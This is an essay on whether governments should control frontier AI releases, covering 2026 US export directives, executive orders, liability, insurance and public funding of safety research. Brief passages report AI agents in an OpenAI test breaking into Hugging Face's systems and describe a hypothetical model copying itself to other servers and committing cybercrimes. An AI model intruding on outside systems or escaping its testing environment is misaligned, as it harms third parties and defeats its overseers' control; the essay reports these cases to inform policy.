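# The Case for Government Leadership in Steering Advanced AI

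## What government leadership means and who decides now

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI systems at a given time. In 2026 these are large models that write software, answer questions in most fields and work through long tasks on a computer with little supervision. The few companies or state bodies that train them are called frontier developers. The best known are American companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. They mostly decide for themselves what to build, how to test it and when to release it.

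Supporters of government leadership want a public authority to have the final say on what frontier developers may build and release, with the power to enforce its decisions. A developer could argue with the authority but not overrule it, and would face penalties for going ahead anyway. Officials would not need to design models or approve each one, because a reserve power to stop releases would be enough.

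Any such authority has to know whom it governs, but which systems count as "most capable" changes over time. American policymakers have tried several ways of setting the threshold. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in the House of Representatives, covers only developers that train models with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). The AI Kill Switch Act, another House bill, sets financial thresholds. Training must cost over $100 million at US cloud prices, and an operator that offers the system to others must have earned at least $500 million from it the year before, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed in June 2026, relies on tests of a model's cyber capabilities.

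Each method has a drawback. Officials can estimate computing before training begins, but the figure is only a rough guide to what the finished model can do. Capability tests measure the danger more directly, but only once there is a model to test. The Kill Switch bill covers systems that a company offers to third parties, so it would miss a model that a developer keeps in-house. This gap matters in practice because the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model.

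### One release under four arrangements

People often use "government control" to describe arrangements that leave very different people in charge. Anthropic's 2026 release of two models, Claude Fable 5 for the general public and the more capable Mythos 5, helps distinguish these arrangements.

When the government's role is advisory, officials examine a model and the developer decides whether to release it. Anthropic chose to launch Fable 5 after this kind of examination. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the US government, the UK's AI Security Institute, private organisations and Anthropic's own teams spent thousands of hours in total attacking the model's safeguards in the weeks before launch.

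Funding gives a government somewhat more influence. If the US government had supplied part of the computing for Fable 5, it could have attached conditions on testing or release. But a developer with other investors can turn down the funding, and then the company still decides.

A government can own part of an AI company without leading it, because its control depends on its voting rights. In *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?*, Kalash (2026) notes reports that OpenAI has discussed giving the US government a 5 per cent stake. He recommends that states hold such shares through a separate public fund, with voting rights capped or suspended. A government with that kind of stake in Anthropic would have shared in the profits of Fable 5 but had no say in its release. A government that owned Anthropic outright could have stopped the release, but its shares would have given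 it no control over OpenAI or Google. Kalash also warns that a state with money in an AI company may become less willing to investigate it, so ownership could even weaken government leadership.

Leadership looks more like the Commerce Department's action on 12 June, when it sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence before any foreign person, including Anthropic's own foreign staff, could access Claude Fable 5 or Mythos 5. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. It complied, though it called the decision a misunderstanding. On 26 June the department exempted certain trusted partners for Mythos 5. On 30 June it withdrew the licence requirement, in a letter that Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) quotes. By then Anthropic had agreed to a set of security commitments,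 according to The Next Web's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*.

For 18 days, a public authority had the final say over a frontier model. This was an odd form of leadership, since the department had restricted only foreign access and the general shutdown followed from a technical limit at Anthropic. The legal basis was also new. The department relied on a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to place interim controls on emerging technologies, and on a rule against diversion to foreign military intelligence. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that the department had never before claimed jurisdiction over an AI model as such. The department had also told industry in three advisory opinions that remote use of cloud software is not an export, and a bill to extend its authority to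 remote access was still pending in Congress. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

In the same month, by contrast, OpenAI limited its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners because the government asked it to, according to *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The request was formally advice, but a company that has just watched the government take a competitor's product off the market will probably take it as more than that.

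### What Executive Order 14409 provides and rules out

Ten days before the letter to Anthropic, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which took the opposite approach. Much of the order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), concerns the defence of government networks and a clearinghouse for software vulnerabilities, but Section 3 deals with the release of frontier models.

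That section gave agencies 60 days to create a classified process for measuring the cyber capabilities of AI models and a voluntary framework for developers. Under the classified process, the director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer that joins the framework can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before the model goes to other trusted partners, and work with officials to choose those partners.

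Section 3(c) then states that nothing in the section authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. This is narrower than a ban on licensing. Officials cannot use section 3 to require licences, but Congress can still pass a law requiring them, and section 5 preserves agencies' existing authority under other laws. The Commerce Department's letter relied on export-control law, so it did not breach the wording of the order, even though it fitted the policy badly.

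The remaining system is advisory. Access lasts at most thirty days, with no minimum, and the order attaches no consequence to a finding that a model is dangerous. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the scheme could also leave gaps if major developers decline to take part, officials draw the criteria narrowly or the review is too short to find the risks. It also notes that the order relies on existing budgets. It treats the choice between keeping the voluntary approach and requiring testing before release as a question for Congress.

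### Who can compel what in December 2026

Congress had not answered that question by early December. In late November the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee and the Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act was rewriting that bill, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). The executive branch still works mainly by agreement. A federal task force, the Super Intelligence Force, began work in October with a 120-day clock and told developers to report incidents, according to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026). On 3 December its members met the companies that had signed a voluntary White House accord and set target dates for outside auditors and board reviews, according to *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026).

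American states have passed binding AI laws, and the White House has tried to curb them. President Trump's Executive Order 14365 of December 2025 directed a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws, and it cut off some federal broadband money to states with "onerous" ones. The order alone leaves these laws in force, because overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress.

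| Jurisdiction | What public authorities can compel | What stays with the developer |
|---|---|---|
| US federal government | Licences for foreign access to a model, under export-control law; the use against Anthropic is legally disputed | Whether to submit a model for testing, and most release decisions |
| US states | In California, published safety frameworks and reports of serious incidents, with fines | The release decision |
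| European Union | Information and access for evaluation; the Commission can also restrict or recall a model and impose fines | The first release, which needs no prior licence |
| United Kingdom | No release power specific to frontier AI; the AI Security Institute tests by agreement | Whether to cooperate, and the release decision |
| China | Security assessment and filing before many generative AI services open to the public; regulators can suspend a service | Research and internal use with no service to the public |

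The powers held by Chinese and European regulators come closest to government leadership. Chinese regulators can act before a public launch, while the European Commission can act mostly after one. Both sets of powers cover what reaches users. None of the rules in the table requires a permit to train a model, so the developer generally decides whether to build one, even where a state can stop its release.

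### The argument as a chain

The case for going further links five claims, and each of them proves less than its supporters sometimes suggest.

The case for government leadership starts with externalities, which are harms to outsiders that market prices leave out. If a frontier model helps someone attack a power grid, the people who lose electricity had no part in the sale of the model. A developer that counts only its own losses will take more risk than the public would choose. Someone must therefore intervene, but it doesn't follow that a state will do it well, or that officials should decide which models are released. Courts could instead make developers pay damages, or a legislature could tax risky activity or require insurance. Safety research raises a similar problem, since a company that pays for a useful finding cannot keep all of the benefit. That is a reason for governments to fund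 the research, which they can do without giving developers orders.

Competition between developers may also lead them to hurry even if all would prefer to go slower, because a company that delays a model for more testing may lose customers and investors to one that does not. No developer can fix this by dropping out of the race on its own. This supports a rule that binds all competitors at once, but a government need not write it. An industry agreement would work if its members could enforce it on each other. National governments may also find the race hard to control, because one country's rules do not bind developers in another.

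The argument for government leadership starts with the state's power to coerce. Only a state can lawfully compel a company to open its records, fine it for refusing, or imprison the people responsible. Anthropic thought the June directive was wrong but obeyed it the same day, and it probably would not have done the same for a trade association. Rules that need this kind of force therefore need government, but government can enforce standards that independent experts write and check. Its power to stop a release also does not show that it knows when to do so.

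The claim that the public has a right to decide is more about who should have authority than about who would make better decisions. Frontier AI may expose millions of people to risks they never accepted, and voters can remove a government but not a company's chief executive. If this claim is correct, a developer has no right to decide on such risks, even if it would decide wisely. The claim does not support governments that their people cannot remove. It also favours open legislation over private orders. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) objected that one-off directives like the one in June leave the public uninformed about the threat, and without that information people can hardly judge the decision.

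National security is a separate reason for state involvement, and it would hold even if markets priced every harm. Governments want dangerous capabilities for themselves and want to keep them from adversaries. These aims do not always favour caution. Three days after signing Executive Order 14409, Trump issued a memorandum directing security agencies to work with industry to make the most advanced models widely available to their own staff. Taken alone, the security interest justifies control over who gets access, but it could justify faster development as easily as slower.

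The arguments from unpriced harm, the race between developers and the government's coercive power depend on one another. There is little reason to restrain the race unless the harm is serious, and if there were no race, developers might restrain themselves without being forced to. The democratic and security arguments do not depend on those three, but they lead to different kinds of government leadership. Leadership justified on democratic grounds answers to voters, while leadership justified by security may favor secrecy.

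### Who argues for what

Advocates of binding federal law want Congress to set rules for every frontier developer and to let officials halt a dangerous system. Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, wrote the Kill Switch bill. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) describes proposals ranging from emergency suspension powers in the FRONTIER Act to a ban on superintelligence. Anthropic partly agrees with these advocates. In its protest against the June directive, it also said that government should be able to block unsafe deployments under a statutory process that is transparent, fair and grounded in technical facts.

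Advocates of nationalisation think that rules leave too much in private hands. *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (Ackerman, 2026) treats the matter as a question of sovereignty and argues that the state should use the Defense Production Act, which lets the president direct private industry, to take over the AI companies without compensation. The economists Taimur Baig and Anthony Annett propose nationalising only parts of the industry. As summarised in The Business Times' *Who should own AI?*, they compare advanced AI with nuclear technology, which can do both great good and great harm, and fear that a few firms will turn economic power into political power. The article replies that a state can contain uranium but not software that has already spread across borders, yet it still argues that the state should "hold the keys" to the few systems capable of a catastrophe. This would give the government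 leadership without ownership, which suggests that the two sides of the nationalisation debate disagree less about state control than about state ownership.

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, opposes both public ownership and centralised control of AI. In *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), he argues that people discover which ideas work through market competition, and that political direction would replace that process and damage innovation and free speech. He rejects both "hard" nationalisation, in which the state owns companies outright, and "soft" nationalisation, in which it takes equity or a share of profits. He accepts broad-based taxes and generally applicable regulation, so he might accept a safety rule that covers every frontier developer on equal terms. An official's power to stop one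 company's model is much closer to the central control he objects to, even if the company is privately owned.

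## Why developers do not bear the cost of a catastrophe

The English economist Arthur Pigou gave the classic account of externalities in *The Economics of Welfare* (1920). One of his examples was the railway engine, whose sparks could set fire to woods beside the track. A railway that does not have to pay for the burned trees will run more trains and take fewer precautions than it would if it owned the woods. Pigou thought the state could correct this with taxes, and economists now call a tax equal to the damage done to others a Pigouvian tax.

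The railway and the landowner might also settle the matter themselves, as the economist Ronald Coase pointed out in 1960. The landowner could pay for spark guards, or the railway could pay for the right to burn a strip of trees. But such bargaining only works when few people are involved and they know who they are. A frontier developer cannot bargain with everyone who depends on a power grid, and most of those people do not know that its next model might put them at risk.

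In the *International AI Safety Report*, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) list market failure among the main obstacles to managing AI risks. They explain that companies have less reason to spend on safety when harm is spread across many people, arrives late or is hard to trace. Their example is an AI system that makes fake intimate images. The people in the images suffer psychological and social harm that isn't included in the cost of developing the product.

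Companies that use AI can pass on risk in the same way. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue that the cost of running AI agents is falling too fast for people to keep up with checking their work. A business can then profit from unchecked agents while everyone else bears the risk of their hidden errors. This result comes from an economic model, not from measured losses. The economists propose, among other things, public investment in checking AI and liability rules that make firms pay for rare disasters. These measures fall well short of official control over releases.

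### When a lawsuit is enough

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it afterwards. If a developer expects to pay in full for any damage it causes, it has as much reason as the public to avoid that damage, and no official needs to judge whether its model is safe.

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which had no part in the test but had to investigate and repair the intrusion. No law had required OpenAI to pay for imposing that risk or to carry insurance in case the test went wrong. Hugging Face could be compensated only afterwards, through a settlement or a lawsuit.

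*When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) separates accidents that hurt a developer's customers from accidents that hurt outsiders. Customers can leave a careless developer, so competition gives them some of the protection that the law would otherwise have to provide, but outsiders can't apply that pressure. One of Trout's examples of a catastrophe for outsiders is a model that copies itself to other servers during testing and commits several major cybercrimes before anyone shuts it down. The Hugging Face breach was a milder accident of this type, and ordinary liability can probably cope with it because the victim and the company responsible were known, and that company could almost certainly pay for the damage.

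In *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984), the economist Steven Shavell compared liability and regulation on four points: who knows more about the risk, whether the injurer can pay in full, whether the injurer might escape a lawsuit, and what each system costs to run. Liability tends to do better when companies understand their own risks better than officials do, and it is usually cheaper because courts act only after something has gone wrong. Regulation does better when injurers cannot pay in full or victims are unlikely to sue.

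For frontier AI, these factors point in different directions. Developers know far more than officials about how they trained their models and what went wrong in the process, which favours liability. Running costs matter less than usual because there are only a few frontier developers to inspect. But lawsuits may be hard to bring. Bengio and colleagues note that responsibility for a harm can be divided between the developer, the company that built an application on the model, the business that deployed it and the person who used it. The harm can also be hard to trace to a particular design choice, and the victim of a cyberattack may never learn which model the attacker used.

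The ability to pay depends on the size of the loss, and this is where the case for regulation is strongest.

### The judgment-proof problem

Lawyers call someone "judgment-proof" if they cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, gives the example of a person with $30,000 who might cause $100,000 of damage. This person can lose only $30,000, so a $100,000 accident is no worse for them than a $30,000 one. Likewise, an electricity company with $100 million in assets can lose only $100 million, even if its nuclear plant could do billions of dollars of damage. The company might therefore build a plant that it should not build, and it might also spend too little on running the plant safely.

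Now take a frontier developer worth $1 trillion. Suppose that releasing its next model has a 0.1 per cent chance of causing $20 trillion of harm, which is about two-thirds of what the US economy produces in a year. The expected harm is the probability multiplied by the loss:

0.001 × $20 trillion = $20 billion

The developer can lose no more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is much smaller:

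0.001 × $1 trillion = $1 billion

The developer therefore faces one-twentieth of the expected harm. Suppose it could halve the probability of catastrophe by spending $3 billion on further testing. The lower risk would be worth $10 billion to the public, well above the cost of the testing, but only $500 million to the developer, so on financial grounds the developer would skip the testing.

Shavell's model generalises this. Let *x* be spending on safety, *p(x)* the probability of a catastrophe at that level of spending, *L* the harm and *W* the worth of the firm. The best choice for society is the *x* that minimises *x + p(x)L*. At that level, another dollar of spending reduces expected harm by one dollar. A firm liable for all the harm can lose only *W* when *W* is smaller than *L*, so it minimises *x + p(x)W* instead. It stops spending earlier, when another dollar reduces its own expected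 loss by one dollar. In the example, the last dollar it spends reduces expected harm by $20.

How much a twentyfold gap in incentives reduces safety spending depends on how spending affects the probability of a catastrophe. If each doubling of the safety budget cuts the probability by the same number of percentage points, the firm spends one-twentieth of the right amount. If each doubling halves the probability, it spends between a fifth and a quarter of the right amount. Shavell shows that a firm may spend nothing if its assets are small enough compared with the harm.

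The gap also depends on the size of both the firm and the harm, as these examples show for a 0.1 per cent risk.

| Worth of the firm | Harm from the catastrophe | Expected harm | Firm's expected loss | Share of the harm the firm faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 trillion | $500 billion | $500 million | $500 million | All of it |
| $1 trillion | $20 trillion | $20 billion | $1 billion | 1/20 |
| $50 billion | $500 billion | $500 million | $50 million | 1/10 |
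| $50 billion | $20 trillion | $20 billion | $50 million | 1/400 |

A firm worth a trillion dollars could pay for $500 billion of harm in full. It would lose half its value, so it has a strong financial reason to take care. Such a catastrophe would be among the costliest accidents in history, but liability could in principle still deal with it. The problem arises only when losses exceed the developer's worth, which for a small developer happens with much smaller accidents.

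These figures assume strict liability, under which a firm pays for the harm it causes even if it was careful. Much accident law instead uses negligence, under which a firm pays only if it took too little care. Shavell shows that negligence gives a firm with limited assets a stronger reason to be careful. Suppose the extra testing cost $800 million and a court would treat it as proper care. Under strict liability, the trillion-dollar firm would still refuse, because the testing would save it only $500 million. Under negligence it would agree, because the testing would save it the whole $1 billion. But a court would have to decide what counts as proper care, and there is no settled standard for a new kind of model. The firm would also owe nothing for the $10 billion of expected harm that remains after the testing, so it might release a model that should not be released.

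Companies in this position have little reason to buy insurance. If the person with $30,000 insured against the full $100,000, 70 per cent of the premium would pay for losses that would otherwise fall on others. For the trillion-dollar developer facing $20 trillion of harm, the share would be 95 per cent.

### Harm that leaves nobody to sue

Some researchers and developers think that advanced AI could kill everyone or destroy the courts. In either case, the developer would pay no damages, because no court would be left to award them. Raising the legal penalty, even to $100 trillion, would have no effect on a company that would never have to pay it.

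One anonymous expert surveyed for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of 272 specialists, argued that a developer could make trillions of dollars from AI that can automate the whole economy, but would not have to answer for the deaths if that AI caused human extinction. In the expert's view, this gives the developer a reason to hurry and to spend too little on safety. The survey did not test this argument.

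Human extinction would kill a developer's executives too, so they have a strong reason, apart from the law, to avoid it. But they would weigh their own lives against profits and prestige that go largely to them, while billions of other people would face the same danger for a much smaller share of the gains. Executives may also believe that a rival would take the same risk if they held back, in which case caution would seem to lose them the profits without making them safer.

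### Repairing liability without a leading state

If developers pay too little for the risks they create, the law could make them pay more and leave release decisions to the people who know the models best. This is the most serious objection to basing the case for government leadership on externalities, and two legal scholars have developed it in detail.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposes a way to deal with harms that no court could compensate. In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), he argues that courts should add punitive damages when a model causes a modest accident that could easily have gone much worse. After such an accident, there would still be courts and claimants. The damages would reflect the uninsurable harm that the developer risked, even if the developer was neither malicious nor reckless.

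In the worked example, suppose the release also has a 5 per cent chance of causing a modest accident of the same kind. To make the developer face the full $20 billion of expected harm, a court would divide that sum by 5 per cent and award $400 billion. The developer could pay this, so its incentives would be right even though no one could sue over the catastrophe itself. If the modest accident had only a 1 per cent chance, the award would have to be $2 trillion, and the developer would be judgment-proof again. Weil's method gives this firm the right incentives only if the modest accident is at least 20 times as likely as the catastrophe.

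The method also works only if small accidents and catastrophes have the same causes. Otherwise, a developer that fixes the faults behind small accidents will avoid the damages but may not reduce the risk of a catastrophe. Courts would also have to estimate the harm from a disaster that never happened. American courts face a constitutional obstacle too. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court held that few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would be lawful. An award of $400 billion for an accident that did $1 billion of damage would be 400 times the compensation.

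*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) draws on nuclear power to propose a special liability regime for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause a catastrophic loss or easily could have. Liability would be strict, so victims would not have to prove fault. Only the developer would be liable, which would reduce litigation and keep an insurer from facing claims through several customers for the same disaster. Total liability would be capped, and developers would have to carry insurance up to the cap.

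His model is the regime Congress created with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, when companies were reluctant to build reactors without protection from unlimited claims. Reactor operators must buy private insurance. If an accident costs more than the policy covers, operators across the country contribute to a second layer of compensation, and the Act caps the total. In recent years the two layers have totaled about $16 billion.

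Trout values this system mainly for what it led insurers to do. They formed a pool, American Nuclear Insurers, which sends specialist engineers to inspect plants and recommend improvements. The industry also set up its own inspection body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. The institute once got a utility's chief executive dismissed by passing unheeded warnings to the company's board and the federal regulator. Trout expects AI insurers to behave similarly. They would have little past data, so they would have to study how disasters happen and watch developers closely. If they formed a single pool, they could also fund safety research without worrying that a competitor would benefit.

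Compulsory insurance could also help when developers underestimate the risks. Trout suspects that the most successful developers are the ones that underestimate them most, because more worried competitors hold back. Premiums would make even these developers pay now for a distant and uncertain loss.

For the largest catastrophes, the proposal's weakness is its cap. Trout argues that bankruptcy already limits what a company pays, so a cap well above its assets, backed by insurance, would be an improvement. He also doubts that a cap much higher than $200 billion would make developers more careful, and thinks it would mostly lead them to do less. But a $200 billion cap is below the assets of the trillion-dollar developer in the example, so that developer's expected loss from the $20 trillion catastrophe would fall from $1 billion to $200 million. And if a release is too dangerous to be worth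 its benefits, the law should encourage developers to do less.

By 2025 Trout thought that judgment-proofness mattered less than he had assumed. In his later article, he examines whether frontier developers could pay a $20 billion liability, roughly the most he thinks commercial insurers could cover for one company. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon could pay easily, OpenAI and Anthropic might manage it if investors put in more money, and many start-ups could not. He concludes that other pressures, including the race for market share and founders' overconfidence, distort safety decisions at least as much. He doubts that Sam Altman of OpenAI or Elon Musk of xAI would act very differently if they had to keep $20 billion in cash in case of an accident.

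The finding holds up well for a loss of that size, and the leading start-ups have become much richer since he wrote. But $20 billion reflects what insurers can cover, and a catastrophe could cost far more. The loss in the worked example is 1,000 times that amount. Even the $1.1 trillion of spare capital that Trout reports for all American property and casualty insurers would cover only about a twentieth of it.

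Trout's argument about Altman and Musk also weakens the case for liability as a remedy. If another $20 billion at stake would not change what executives do, larger damages may not either. Trout still favours compulsory insurance, partly because an insurer can inspect a developer and insist on changes, which a court cannot do before an accident. He works for a company that insures AI risks, though he says it did not fund the research.

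### What the repairs need from a state

Both proposals depend on public authority, but so does every contract, so the case for government leadership rests on how much a state would have to decide. Hadfield and Freedman observe in *What Markets Can and Can’t Do for AI Governance* that insurers cannot price AI risk until the law makes clear who is liable for what. They add that much of the necessary law already exists. The state would have to legislate the rest, but developers could still choose what to release.

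Other remedies would require more of officials. A government could require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets, which Shavell (2005) analyses alongside compulsory insurance. This would keep out small firms, including some that could have paid for the harm they were likely to cause, and it would not ensure that developers could pay for losses above the minimum. A government could instead charge a Pigouvian tax on dangerous releases. *Corrective Taxation versus Liability* (Shavell 2011) recommends using liability fully and adding a tax only to make up for lawsuits that victims might never bring. Extinction would leave no one to sue, so in theory it calls for a tax in advance.

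| Remedy | What the state would have to do | What would remain uncovered |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive damages after smaller accidents | Allow awards far larger than the damage done | Catastrophes with no smaller accident beforehand, and awards that exceed a firm's assets |
| Capped liability with compulsory insurance | Define the events, set the cap and stop uninsured developers from operating | Losses above the cap, unless the government guarantees them |
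| Minimum assets | Set the minimum and exclude firms below it | Losses above the minimum |
| Pigouvian tax | Estimate the risk of each release and collect the tax | Any risk that officials underestimate |

To set the tax, officials would need to estimate both the probability and the harm of a catastrophe. For a $20 trillion catastrophe, the right tax is $2 billion if the probability is 0.01 per cent and $200 billion if it is 1 per cent. Nobody can currently estimate the risk of a frontier model that precisely. Officials with the power to block releases would need less information, because they would only have to judge whether the risk is too high, though they could still get that judgment wrong.

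Compulsory insurance resembles government leadership because the state enforces the insurer's decision. If a developer may not operate without cover, an insurer can stop a release by refusing to sell it a policy. Giving insurers this power has some appeal because their own money is at stake, but they have to be able to tell a careful developer from a careless one. Shavell warns that if they cannot, compulsory cover can leave firms taking less care than before, since the insurer pays for accidents and the premium stays the same however careful the firm is. AI insurers would find it difficult to judge a developer's care because, according to Bengio and colleagues, current tests do not reliably detect dangerous capabilities before a model's release.

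The insurer also cares only about losses it might have to pay. With a cap of $200 billion, it would be responsible for 1 per cent of a $20 trillion catastrophe, so it could sensibly approve a release that would be a terrible risk for the public. Somebody else has to take responsibility for the other 99 per cent. Trout expects governments to guarantee risks that private insurers cannot take on, and he would like them to charge developers for this. He presents his scheme as a support for regulation and does not claim that it could replace regulation. The nuclear industry is a precedent for using both, since American reactor operators have always needed a federal licence as well as insurance. A government that guarantees the largest losses has the same reason as any insurer to inspect the developer, set conditions and refuse a risk it considers too great.

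Regulation works before harm occurs, regardless of the developer's wealth or whether anyone survives to sue, but its success depends on officials knowing what to require. For this reason, *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (Shavell, 1984) finds that combining liability with regulation is generally better than using either alone. Even under regulation, a developer that meets the safety standard does not pay for the remaining risk, so it may still release models whose dangers outweigh their benefits. To prevent that, the government would need the power to refuse a release even when the developer has followed every rule.

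## Safety research and testing as public goods

When a developer pays for safety research, most of the benefit goes to others, just as most of the harm may fall on others when a developer causes a catastrophe. If Anthropic found a reliable way to detect deception in a model, OpenAI and Google could use the method too, and their customers would be safer.

Economists analyse this problem with the concept of a public good. Such a good is non-rival, meaning one person can use it without leaving less for others, and non-excludable, meaning nobody can keep out people who do not pay. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel et al., 2025) uses these properties to sort goods into four types. An oil reserve is a private good, with neither property. A satellite network is a club good, because many people can use it at once but its owner can turn away those who do not pay. Ocean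 fish are a common good, open to anyone but easy to use up. A stable climate is a public good, because it has both properties.

### Which safety products qualify

Published alignment research, which studies how to make AI systems do what people intend, comes closest to a pure public good, because any developer can apply a published method without using it up. But the company that develops a method can keep it secret, so it decides whether the method becomes a public good. Blomquist and colleagues point out that the scarce inputs to this research (computing, funding and skilled researchers) are all rival and excludable, even when the knowledge they produce is not.

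Methods for evaluating models are non-rival too, but publishing a test in full can ruin it. Once the questions are public, developers can train models on them, and a high score means little. Testers can avoid this by keeping the questions private and publishing the method and the scores, which customers, insurers and officials can use.

Incident data would be valuable to every developer. A company that knows exactly how OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face can check its own tests for the same weakness. But the developer involved usually holds the records, and publishing them may bring it lawsuits and bad press. Incident data is therefore a public good only if someone persuades or compels the developer to release it.

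A model's safeguards are largely private goods. Training that stops one model from deleting a customer's files does nothing for a competitor's model, and the developer can charge for the extra reliability. But safeguards against cyberattacks also protect outsiders who pay nothing, so developers may spend too little on them.

### Why one developer stops too early

The economist Paul Samuelson worked out how much of a public good a society should provide in *The Pure Theory of Public Expenditure* (1954). For a private good such as bread, each buyer compares the price with their own benefit, because only one person can eat a given loaf. Everyone can use the same unit of a public good, so its benefits add up. Society should keep providing more until the sum of everyone's marginal benefit, or benefit from one more unit, equals the marginal cost:

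MB₁ + MB₂ + … + MBₙ = MC

Suppose there are five identical developers, and each safety study costs $10 million. The first studies answer the most useful questions, so each new study is worth less than the one before.

| Study | Benefit to one developer | Benefit to all five | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | $12 million | $60 million | $10 million |
| Second | $9 million | $45 million | $10 million |
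| Third | $6 million | $30 million | $10 million |
| Fourth | $4 million | $20 million | $10 million |
| Fifth | $2 million | $10 million | $10 million |
| Sixth | $1 million | $5 million | $10 million |

A developer acting alone would pay for the first study and stop, because the second would cost it $10 million and bring in only $9 million. The other four developers would pay for nothing, since they could read the first study for free. The industry would produce one study, although five would be worth their cost to the developers as a group. If people outside the industry gained as much as the developers did, a sixth study would be worth paying for too.

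The economist Mancur Olson argued that a large enough beneficiary may pay for a public good alone. Blomquist and colleagues apply this idea to states. The United States has about 340 million people to protect, so it could gain from funding safety research even if no other country contributed.

### How much safety would be worth buying

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, estimates how much that might justify. He starts with the value that American agencies give to a life when they write safety rules, which is about $10 million. If AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everyone, removing that risk is worth this much to each person:

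0.01 × $10 million = $100,000

The payment is more than a year's GDP per person, which is about $85,000. But it would protect the rest of a person's life, so it makes sense to spread it out. Over 20 years it comes to $5,000 a year, which Jones puts at roughly 5 per cent of GDP.

That is the value of removing the whole risk, and real spending might remove only part of it. Jones therefore models the risk that remains after spending *x*:

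δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

Here *δ₀* is the risk with no spending, *φ* is the largest share of that risk that spending can remove, and *α* measures how effective the spending is. In the baseline case, the risk is 1 per cent over ten years and spending can remove at most half of it. Spending an entire year's GDP would lower the risk to 0.75 per cent. Jones treats the country as a single person, so his calculation counts everyone's benefit, as Samuelson's condition requires.

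In Jones's model, optimal spending to reduce the risk is 15.8 per cent of GDP a year in the baseline case. This falls to 5.9 per cent if money can remove only a fifth of the risk, and rises to 29.5 per cent if the calculation includes one future generation the size of the present population. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different assumptions and no weight on future generations. Optimal spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP and was at least 1 per cent in 65 per cent of the runs. It was zero in a third of them, because the risk was small or the money did little to reduce it. It would also be zero with a risk of 0.1 per cent and the other baseline assumptions.

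The baseline result is hard to reconcile with the simple calculation. Spending 15.8 per cent of GDP for ten years would cost about $134,000 per person and lower the risk from 1 per cent to 0.67 per cent, a reduction worth only about $33,000 at $10 million a life. The model seems to compare the effect of ten years of spending with the cost of one year, which would make all the recommended spending levels too high.

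The value of a life still gives a useful test of whether the money is worth spending. One per cent of US GDP is more than $310 billion a year, according to Gilson (2026), who interviewed Jones for Stanford's business school. Over ten years that is $3.1 trillion, which would have to save 310,000 lives on average to be justified at $10 million a life. For 340 million Americans, this means lowering the risk from 1 per cent to about 0.91 per cent. On Jones's baseline assumption about effectiveness, the money would lower it only to about 0.97 per cent, so it would have to be almost three times as effective as he assumes.

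Safety spending might well pass the test, because the first few billion dollars could fund the most promising work, and because the test counts only American lives even though a good safety method would protect people everywhere. But nobody has measured how much a dollar of safety spending reduces the risk of extinction, and the test's result depends heavily on that number.

Shulman and Thornley argue that standard cost-benefit analysis already implies that governments should spend much more on preventing catastrophes, even without any special concern for the distant future. This general case for spending more does not depend on Jones's model.

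### What governments and donors spend now

Current spending is far below 1 per cent of GDP. The entries in the *AI safety funder bulletin*, a digest of grantmakers, add up to about $550 million for 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion for 2026. More than half comes from one foundation, Coefficient Giving. Many of the entries are best guesses, and some money may be counted twice. The total also includes some funding for policy work and training.

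Governments spend much less. Congress gave the National Institute of Standards and Technology $55 million for AI research and measurement, including $10 million for the federal centre that evaluates AI models, according to a letter from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026). DSIT, the British technology ministry, allocated the AI Security Institute £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million a year after that in its research plans. In October 2026 the British government promised the institute another £120 million, according to The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks*.

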